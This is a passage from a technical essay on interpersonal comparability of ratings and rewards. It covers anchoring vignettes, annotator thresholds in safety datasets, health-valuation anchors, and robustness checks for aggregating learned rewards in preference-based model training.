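Anchoring vignettes work only if people picture the vignettes alike (vignette equivalence) and rate them by the standards they use for themselves (response consistency). Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both assumptions on older people in England. 1,782 people aged 50 and over rated their own memory and concentration, and 1,280 people aged 60 and over rated their own mobility. They also rated three imaginary people on each topic. The mobility vignettes included Tom, who has swollen legs and has to make an effort to walk around his home, and Robert, who walks 200 metres easily but is tired after a kilometre.

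If everyone pictures Tom and Robert at the same two levels, the perceived gap between them cannot depend on who rates them. On both topics, the gaps between characters varied systematically with people's characteristics, particularly education, so Bago d'Uva and colleagues rejected vignette equivalence. An earlier, simpler check tests whether people put the characters in the intended order. More than 93% did, so that check would have given little reason to doubt the assumption.

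Testing response consistency requires outside evidence about people's health. The researchers used nine tests of memory and other mental abilities. For mobility, they used a timed walk and questions about specific tasks such as climbing stairs. If these measures capture everything relevant, people with the same results who rate themselves differently must be using different thresholds. On both topics, people applied different thresholds to themselves than to the vignettes. For example, people under 65 who were not working rated their own memory and concentration as worse than their test results implied, but they were not as strict about the vignettes. This fits the suspicion that some people overstate health problems to justify not working. Annotators who gain from appearing badly served could also overstate their problems, and vignettes would not reveal it.

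A weaker test compares only the distances between thresholds and needs fewer assumptions. Using this test, the researchers rejected response consistency for mobility but not for memory and concentration.

A method can be useful even if its assumptions are not exactly true, so Bago d'Uva and colleagues also checked whether the vignette correction brought self-ratings closer to the objective measures. Instead, the correction lowered the correlation between them from 0.508 to 0.459 for memory and concentration, and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility. The researchers cite another study in which vignettes improved self-reports of drinking, perhaps because drinking is a narrower concept. For a developer, this suggests writing vignettes about specific outcomes, such as whether a program ran, rather than about being well served in general.

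The assumptions seem to fail most clearly in comparisons between cultures, where people would most like to use them. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults* tested them on people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed between countries. Vignette equivalence held within some countries, mainly in Africa, and failed within others, mainly in Asia.

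A set of vignettes that passes the equivalence test may still not be equivalent. If one group pictures every character as worse off than another group does, and by the same amount, the gaps between characters stay the same and the test doesn't detect the shift. Bago d'Uva and colleagues explain that a model cannot be estimated if it allows for both such a shift and different thresholds. Vignettes, like choices, therefore leave a free constant for each group, which the equivalence assumption sets to zero.

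### Where annotators draw the line

Labels such as "harmful" and "acceptable" leave even more room for interpretation than a vignette does. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) analysed eight datasets of safety ratings and sorted the raters into cultural zones, which are groups of countries with similar values. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict their ratings even after accounting for demographic traits such as age and gender. About 10% of items were likely to be labelled safe unless certain cultures were represented among the raters. But on average, zones explained only about 5% of the variance between raters, so giving each culture its own threshold would leave most individual differences in place.

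In the basic version of their model, belonging to a zone raises or lowers a person's ratings by a fixed amount. The members of a zone might give higher ratings because they apply the word "harmful" more readily, or because the content would do them more harm. Adding the same number to the harm a person perceives and to their threshold for calling it harmful leaves every label unchanged. *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data* (2025) states more generally that, without some restriction on how thresholds differ, nobody can tell whether a difference in ratings comes from the thresholds or from the underlying quantity being rated. But knowing which group has the stricter threshold can be enough. If group G has a stricter standard for "satisfied" than group H, and its members still report being satisfied more often, then G is more satisfied.

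Some models appear to separate the two. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, on 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people rated for hatefulness. The log-odds that a rater chooses one category rather than the next milder one are

comment's score − question's difficulty − rater's threshold − category's threshold.

The model gives each comment a single score for all raters. If every comment is more hurtful to the members of one group, the model will estimate low thresholds for them. Separating scores from thresholds therefore depends on assuming that all raters perceive the same hatefulness in a given comment.

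Sachdeva and Boudol also fitted the model to ratings from nine AI models. The resulting order of the comments was nearly the same as for people, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But compared with the other survey questions, the AI models applied the label "hate speech" more readily than people did, and "dehumanising" less readily. A developer who uses an AI judge to determine which answers pass a threshold may therefore be applying a different threshold than people would, even if the judge ranks the answers as people do.

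*Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026) comes closer to separating perception from thresholds, because each of the 16,221 US respondents in its data rated how toxic a comment was, from 0 to 4, and then said whether it should be removed. Women rated the same comments as very slightly less toxic than men did, but wanted removal more often (33% compared with 30%). Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents gave toxicity ratings 0.28 points higher than other respondents, but wanted removal only a little more often (33% compared with 31%). Chen and Lee estimate that, when respondents gave a comment the top toxicity rating, women's odds of wanting it removed were about twice men's, and the odds for lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were about a quarter of those for everyone else.

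These groups seem to differ in how much toxicity they will tolerate, but that conclusion assumes they use the toxicity scale the same way. The same pattern would appear if lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents simply gave higher numbers to the same perceived toxicity. Chen and Lee's simulations of moderation depend on a similar assumption. Under several realistic mixes of moderators, removing comments reduced the toxicity that lesbian, gay and bisexual users perceived by 9% to 11%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users. Doubling all of a group's ratings would not change these percentages, but adding a constant to them would. The comparison therefore assumes that "not at all toxic" is the same zero for everyone.

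A stricter threshold can also reflect different values or needs rather than a different understanding of the word. Two people may agree on how toxic a comment is and disagree about free speech. Bago d'Uva and colleagues give an example from health, where the same physical ability can mean a different capacity for work in different occupations, so reported work capacity can legitimately vary with occupation. A nurse checking a drug dose also has good reason to accept fewer answers than someone writing a quiz. A developer who corrects for the nurse's strictness removes a real difference in how well the answers serve the two people.

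How disagreement varies across items gives some evidence about its cause. Someone who just applies "harmful" more readily should rate every kind of content higher, apart from effects at the ends of the scale. *PluriHarms* (2026), the source of the harm ratings mentioned earlier, reports that the effect of annotators' traits on their ratings depends on the content of the prompt. This suggests that the annotators differ in more than how readily they call something harmful.

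Disagreement that clusters near a boundary between categories is weaker evidence that reference points differ between people. In the HateXplain dataset, annotators disagreed about 68% of posts labelled offensive, 51% of those labelled hate speech and 36% of those labelled normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) interprets this as consistent with annotators having different thresholds for hate speech. But "offensive" lies between the other two categories, so random errors could produce a similar pattern.

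In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) do not assume that all raters share a scale. They measure how closely each group's harm ratings follow a chosen standard, using AI-generated images that people rated from 0 to 4. Higher scores from Latinx and East Asian groups were the least reliable sign of greater severity when the standard was the judgment of trained experts, but higher scores from Black groups were the least reliable when the standard was the judgment of the other raters. So which group seems to misuse the scale depends on whose judgment counts as correct. Mishra and colleagues say that no purely quantitative method can explain why the groups differ, and they recommend adding qualitative research.

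### Death and full health as anchors

Health economists have long had the same problem. In a choice experiment, people say which of two health states they would prefer, and a statistical model gives each state a value. The zero and unit of these values are arbitrary, as they are for fitted rewards. To compare treatments that lengthen life with treatments that improve it, economists need a scale on which full health is 1 and being dead is 0. A year in a state worth 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a quality-adjusted life year.

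*A comparison of methods for converting DCE values* (Rowen, Brazier and Van Hout, 2014) describes two established ways to anchor the scale. In the first, some choices include immediate death as an option, and the analyst divides each state's distance below full health by death's distance below full health. The second uses a time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state. If the answer for the worst state is four years, its value is 0.4, and the analyst rescales the choice values to match.

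Suppose the choices put a mild illness 2 points below full health, the worst state 4 points below and death 5 points below.

| Anchor | Mild illness | Worst state |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 1 − 2/5 = 0.6 | 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 |
| Time trade-off of 0.4 for the worst state | 1 − 2 × (0.6/4) = 0.7 | 0.4 |

Rowen and colleagues compared the methods on asthma, using choices from 263 people and time trade-offs from 307. Both anchoring methods missed the average time trade-off values by 0.075 to 0.093. Two new methods, which use time trade-offs for many states instead of one, missed by 0.052 to 0.084. Judging the methods against time trade-off values favours those that use more time trade-off data. Rowen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no gold standard.

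The death anchor also works badly for people who think none of the health states they are asked about is worse than death. In the UK, they made up 15% of respondents for one common health questionnaire, and the share can reach 66% for another. If someone never chooses death, the best-fitting distance to death is infinite, as with annotators who always pick the same answer, and every illness then seems almost harmless by comparison.

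*Immediate Death* shows how much the anchor can matter. The table gives the estimated loss in value, on the scale from 0 to 1, from the most severe mobility problems. The alternative to the death anchor uses people's choices between health and length of life.

| Anchor | Every year counts equally | Time preferences may be nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate death | 0.153 | 0.284 |
| Length of life | 0.469 | 0.361 |

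Under the assumption that every year counts equally, changing the anchor triples the loss. A more flexible assumption about time removes most of the discrepancy, which suggests that much of it came from a poor model of how people value future years. So anchors that seem to conflict can agree better under a better model of people's answers.

Individual respondents can also have a large effect on the result. Webb, O'Dwyer and colleagues (2020), in *Transforming discrete choice experiment latent scale values for EQ-5D-3L*, used 1,450 people's ratings of being dead and other states to anchor the values estimated from choices, and checked how much each respondent influenced the result. A developer could run the same check on annotators' acceptability thresholds.

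### Equal treatment instead of measurement

All these comparisons concern where death belongs on the scale. None shows that the step from death to full health is worth the same to two people, yet the convention sets its value to 1 for everyone. Jakubczyk (2022), in *What if 0 is not equal to 0?*, objects that this gives unjustified weight to people who care more about quality of life than about its length.

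Suppose Ben thinks no state is worse than death, so the largest gain he could have is 1. Carla puts the worst state at −1, so curing her of it would be a gain of 2. Carla's views about quality of life can therefore count for more in an average of their values. Jakubczyk proposes setting everyone's largest possible gain to the same number, which resembles range normalisation. If that number is 1, all Carla's values shrink by half, so saving her life for a year in full health counts for 0.5, while saving Ben's counts for 1. Each method makes a different quantity equal for everyone, and Ben's and Carla's choices can't show which quantity is really equal.

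The usual convention is easier to defend as a rule about how to treat patients. If researchers discovered that cheerful people get twice as much out of a year of life as gloomy people, few of us would want hospitals to put cheerful patients first. We would still count everyone's healthy years equally, which shows that the equality never depended on measuring how much people enjoy life. A developer can adopt a similar rule, for instance by giving a refusal the value 0 and a fully satisfactory answer the value 1 for every user. The developer could argue that users deserve equal consideration, whether or not a refusal leaves them all equally badly off.

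### Evidence about equal welfare

A developer who wants to claim that groups are equally well off at an anchor can look for evidence of how well the anchor serves each group. If the reference policy answers 90% of G's factual questions correctly but only 60% of H's, it probably doesn't serve the two groups equally well. The developer could also compare how often members of each group rephrase a question, give up or lose time to a mistake. These measures would serve the same purpose as walking speed in the study by Bago d'Uva and colleagues.

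People who can use the model in more than one way offer another kind of evidence. For example, bilingual users could choose a language for each question. If they nearly always chose English, even when they had to wait a minute for the answer, the model probably serves them worse in their other language. Their choices can show this because the comparison is between two situations for the same person. Applying the result to people who speak only one of the languages requires assuming that they have similar needs.

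No behavioural data could show whether the two groups are equally well off. If we add the same amount to group H's welfare in every situation, and raise every threshold its members use in ratings by that amount, their choices, ratings and waiting times all stay the same. Vignettes can't reveal the change either, because people who are more content in every situation may imagine the characters as more content too. To conclude that the groups are equally well off, a developer would again have to assume that people are broadly alike.

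## How much does the choice of scale change the outcome?

A developer who cannot show that one scale is correct can still check whether using another would change the resulting model. If fitted rewards, normalised rewards and ratings all lead to much the same model, the choice among them has little practical importance. Published experiments give only indirect evidence of how often this happens, but a developer can run the check with little effort.

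### Disagreement in four datasets

Rescaling people's rewards can change which of two options has the higher total only if people disagree about which option is better. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured disagreement in four datasets. In the first, people chose which of two patients should get a kidney. In the second, 19 people involved with a food charity each made 45 choices about where a donation should go. The third was Moral Machine, a large online collection of trolley problems. In the fourth, 2,387 annotators compared chatbot answers for Community Alignment.

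The researchers described each option by 5 to 20 features, such as a patient's years on the waiting list, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices to get that person's weight for every feature. People often disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against an option in the trolley and chatbot data, while in the kidney and food data they mostly agreed on the direction but differed in how much the feature counted.

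The choice of scale can change the outcome even when people agree on the sign of every weight, because they may still weigh features in different proportions. Suppose Ana gives a recipient's poverty a weight of 3 and distance a weight of −1, while Ben's weights are 1 and −3. Both favour recipients who are poor and nearby. If one recipient is a unit poorer and a unit further away than the other, Ana prefers that recipient by 2 points and Ben prefers the other by 2 points. The units of their rewards then determine which recipient has the higher total. If all of Ana's weights were instead three times Ben's, the two would prefer the same option in every pair, and it would not matter whether Ana cared more or just chose more consistently.

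The share of people who prefer the more popular option is a better guide, because the choice of scale doesn't affect it. The table gives the average share, which can be calculated from the majority margins that Wojtowicz and colleagues report.

| Dataset | Main difference between people's weights | Average majority | Welfare lost if a randomly drawn person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | Size | 83% | 15.7% |
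| Chatbot answers | Direction | 80% | 26.0% |
| Food donation | Size | 76% | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | Direction | 71% | 41.8% |

People disagreed more about actual food donations than about chatbot answers, although they agreed more about the individual features.

The last column shows how far the total of fitted rewards falls below its highest achievable value when a randomly drawn person settles each question. This rule ignores how strongly people feel, but much of the loss could come from the random draw itself, so it may not measure how much the scale matters. Suppose 80 people prefer one option, 20 prefer the other, and each stands to gain or lose one point compared with a coin toss. Choosing the majority's option gives a total of 60 points, while the random draw gives 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 60 = 36 on average. The loss is 40%, even though everyone has the same amount at stake.

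Wojtowicz and colleagues also varied a precision setting that multiplies everyone's weights by the same number. In the chatbot data, higher precision made welfare more unequal across annotators under the welfare-maximising model, pooled training and the random draw. But a common multiplier cannot change which option has the higher total, only how reliably the model picks it, so these results do not show what happens when one person's consistency rises and other people's stays the same.

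The fitted sizes also depend on the data and the model. The researchers applied the same penalty on large weights to everyone, and chatbot annotators qualified with as few as 20 choices, so annotators who made more choices could end up with larger weights. In the kidney data, 23% of comparisons repeated an earlier question, and people gave a different answer on 6.9% of those. On the repeated questions, the standard model predicted 89.9% of choices correctly and a model with squared terms 92.5%, so some of what looked like noise under the standard model was a pattern it could not express.

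Their comparison of these two models suggests a direct test for scales. They assumed the squared model was right and calculated how much welfare a developer would lose by following the simpler one. The loss was 1.1% in the kidney data and 4.0% in the chatbot data. A developer could likewise find the set of answers with the highest total fitted reward and the set with the highest total normalised reward, then calculate how far each falls short of the maximum on the other scale. If both shortfalls are small, the choice between the two scales hardly matters.

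Sampling error is a useful benchmark for such a test. Wojtowicz and colleagues split each person's choices into two random halves and used each half to estimate how much including one person changes another's welfare. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.90 in the kidney data, but only 0.39 in the chatbot data and 0.08 in the trolley data. If estimates from two halves of the same data differ as much as estimates from two scales, collecting more choices is more urgent than choosing a scale.

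### Random scales in a simulation

Alamdari and colleagues varied people's scales directly. In their simulation, an inspector looks after five warehouses and can visit at most one at a time. A neglected warehouse can become risky and then have an incident. Each simulated person cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points for an incident at one of them, multiplied by a random personal factor between 0.25 and the number of people. With ten people, one person's losses can therefore count 40 times as much as another's.

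The researchers applied several rules to these rewards and scored the resulting policies on a normalised scale, where 0 is a person's worst possible result and 1 is the best. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and the geometric mean, which is close to 0 if anyone gets almost nothing. Both are averaged over random versions of the task.

| Rule | Gini, five people with one warehouse each | Geometric mean, same five | Gini, ten people with overlapping interests | Geometric mean, same ten |
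|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of raw rewards | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Leximin | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Volume-based Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

When five people each cared about a different warehouse, maximizing the sum almost entirely neglected one person's interests. The random factors caused less harm when people's interests overlapped, although that version also had more people. Leximin was sensitive to the factors too. Rewards in this task are penalties, so a large factor makes a person look worse off, and under leximin the inspector then visits that person's warehouses more often.

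The simulation shows that arbitrary scales can have a large effect when interests conflict. Whether the sum did badly depends on what the factors mean. If a person with a factor of 10 really suffers 40 times as much from an incident as a person with a factor of 0.25, a utilitarian would want the inspector to favour the first person. Scoring everyone on a normalised scale assumes that the factors mean nothing. Alamdari and colleagues did not test a sum of normalised rewards, which the factors could not have affected, so their results don't show that voting rules do better than such a sum.

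### Scoring policies with ratings

Brodkey and colleagues used comparisons to train the coffee policies described earlier but scored them with ratings from 1 to 5. Among 3,369 people, they compared six overlapping groups, including women, people aged 45 or over, and people who rated their own coffee expertise as low.

For the worst-served group, the group-conditioned policy had a distortion of 1.08, better than Nash learning's 1.28 (95% interval for the difference: 0.15 to 0.25). Serving the four coffees equally often, with no training, gave 1.12, which was also better than Nash learning. The simulated people in this test always chose the coffee they had rated higher. Making them less consistent, with β = 4, changed the distortion only to 1.09 for the group-conditioned policy and 1.27 for Nash learning.

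Brodkey and colleagues computed welfare scores by converting the five ratings to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 and averaging them across people, which treats the ratings as comparable. They acknowledge that this assumes equal steps for everyone and that the results depend on giving the lowest rating a utility of zero. Suppose the best single policy gives a group an average of 0.64 and Nash learning gives it 0.50, for a ratio of 1.28. If the worst coffee were worth 0.5 to everyone and the steps stayed the same, the averages would be 1.14 and 1.00, and the ratio would fall to 1.14. Adding the same amount to everyone's utilities preserves the order of the methods within each group. But if the right zero differs between groups, a different group could be the worst served.

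In the main test, the training labels depend only on which coffee each person rated higher, so stretching one person's ratings would change the trained policies' scores but not the policies themselves. The data and code are public, so anyone could rescore the policies with each person's ratings stretched to fill the whole scale and see whether the advantage remains.

### Rankings that hold on every plausible scale

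A developer can treat the fitted units as partly comparable between people, rather than trusting them exactly or rejecting all comparisons. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, pointed out that many ordinary judgments need some comparability but not full comparability, and developed a range of assumptions between the two extremes. As Pivato (2010) describes Sen's model in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, it adds up people's utilities using weights that can vary within limits, and ranks one option above another only if its total is higher for all permitted weights.

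Sen's example was whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Suppose Nero gained 10 points and a million others lost one point each. The fire raised total welfare only if one of Nero's points was worth more than 100,000 of anyone else's. We can rule that out without knowing exactly how Nero's points compare with other people's.

For learned rewards, each weight is a unit factor that multiplies one person's reward gap. Letting these factors vary between ½ and 2 is equivalent to the earlier check for people whose β lies in that range. The table applies this check to the three-person example, where the gaps between X and Y were +3, −1 and −1, and to a second case in which one opponent of X becomes a supporter. The lowest total comes from halving the gaps in favour of X and doubling those against it, and the highest comes from doing the reverse.

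| Reward gaps (X minus Y) | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +3, −1, −1 | 1.5 − 2 − 2 = −2.5 | 6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 | Undetermined |
| +3, +2, −1 | 1.5 + 1 − 2 = 0.5 | 6 + 4 − 0.5 = 9.5 | X is better |

The limits of ½ and 2 are themselves a judgment about how much people's units differ. Instead of fixing them in advance, a developer can report how wide they can be before the result fails. Let P be the total of the gaps in favour of X and N the total against, with P larger. If the factors lie between 1/k and k, X stays ahead as long as

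k < √(P/N).

This gives 1.22 in the first case and 2.24 in the second. If we suppose that everyone has the same gap on a question, we can apply the same formula to the average majorities in the four datasets. The limit is about 2.2 for an 83% majority in the kidney data and 1.5 for a 71% majority in the trolley data. Questions with closer votes have lower limits.

The starting scale matters if the limits are narrow. With fitted rewards, X leads in the first case and stays ahead for any k below 1.22. After range normalisation the gaps are +1, −1 and −1, so Y leads and stays ahead for any k below 1.41. A developer who allowed factors of only 1.2 would get a seemingly robust result on either scale, but the two results would contradict each other. The limits should therefore be wide enough to include every scale the developer takes seriously.

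For large populations, letting every person's factor vary separately is very cautious. Suppose 600 people prefer X by one point and 400 prefer Y by one point. With factors between ½ and 2, Y can have the higher total only if the units of Y's supporters are, on average, more than 1.5 times those of X's supporters. If each person's factor were ½ or 2 at random, regardless of which option they preferred, the total would average 250 points in favour of X with a standard deviation of about 24, so X would almost always win.

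Scale can be correlated with opinion, however. Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent annotators gave higher harm ratings. A compromise is to use one scaling factor for each group whose units might differ, such as people who judge answers in a second language.

Some pairs of answers will remain unranked because neither answer wins on every plausible scale. Pivato argues that rough comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as whether to spend money on disaster relief, and that they let us rank far more options than unanimous agreement does. But a language model has to give some answer to every prompt, so for unranked pairs the developer needs another way to choose, such as a majority vote, or could let users choose.

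### The same check for maximin

Maximin compares levels, so here the developer should vary the offset between groups. In the earlier example, group G values X and Y at 3 and 1, group H values them at 0 and 1, and the developer adds c to both of H's rewards. With no penalty for leaving the reference policy, maximin gives X with probability c/3. Suppose an anchor puts c at 1.5, but the evidence about how well the anchor serves each group only places c between 1 and 2. The probability of X could then be anywhere from 33% to 67%.

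The result is more stable if the model can also give a compromise answer, Z, which G values at 2.6 and H at 1.1. Both groups prefer Z to Y, though G still likes X best.

| Added to H's rewards | Chance of X without Z | Chance of Z when available | Chance of X when Z is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 100% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 67% | 67% | 33% |

The developer could always give Z. At c = 2 this leaves the worse-off group at 2.60 instead of the best possible 2.73, and for c between 1 and 1.5 it gives that group the best possible result. The exact offset is unknown, but ignoring it loses at most 0.13 points.

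For a real model, the developer can use stored answers from the reference policy to calculate the group weights w_g for each plausible offset, as in the discussion of handicaps. The developer can then reweight those answers by exp(Σ w_g·r_g/λ) to predict what the trained model would produce, without training it. The developer should repeat this with different unit factors, because a group's consistency also affects which answers maximin favours. If the predicted answers barely change, one training run is enough. If they change a lot, the developer can see whether the offset or the unit is responsible and look for better evidence about it before training.
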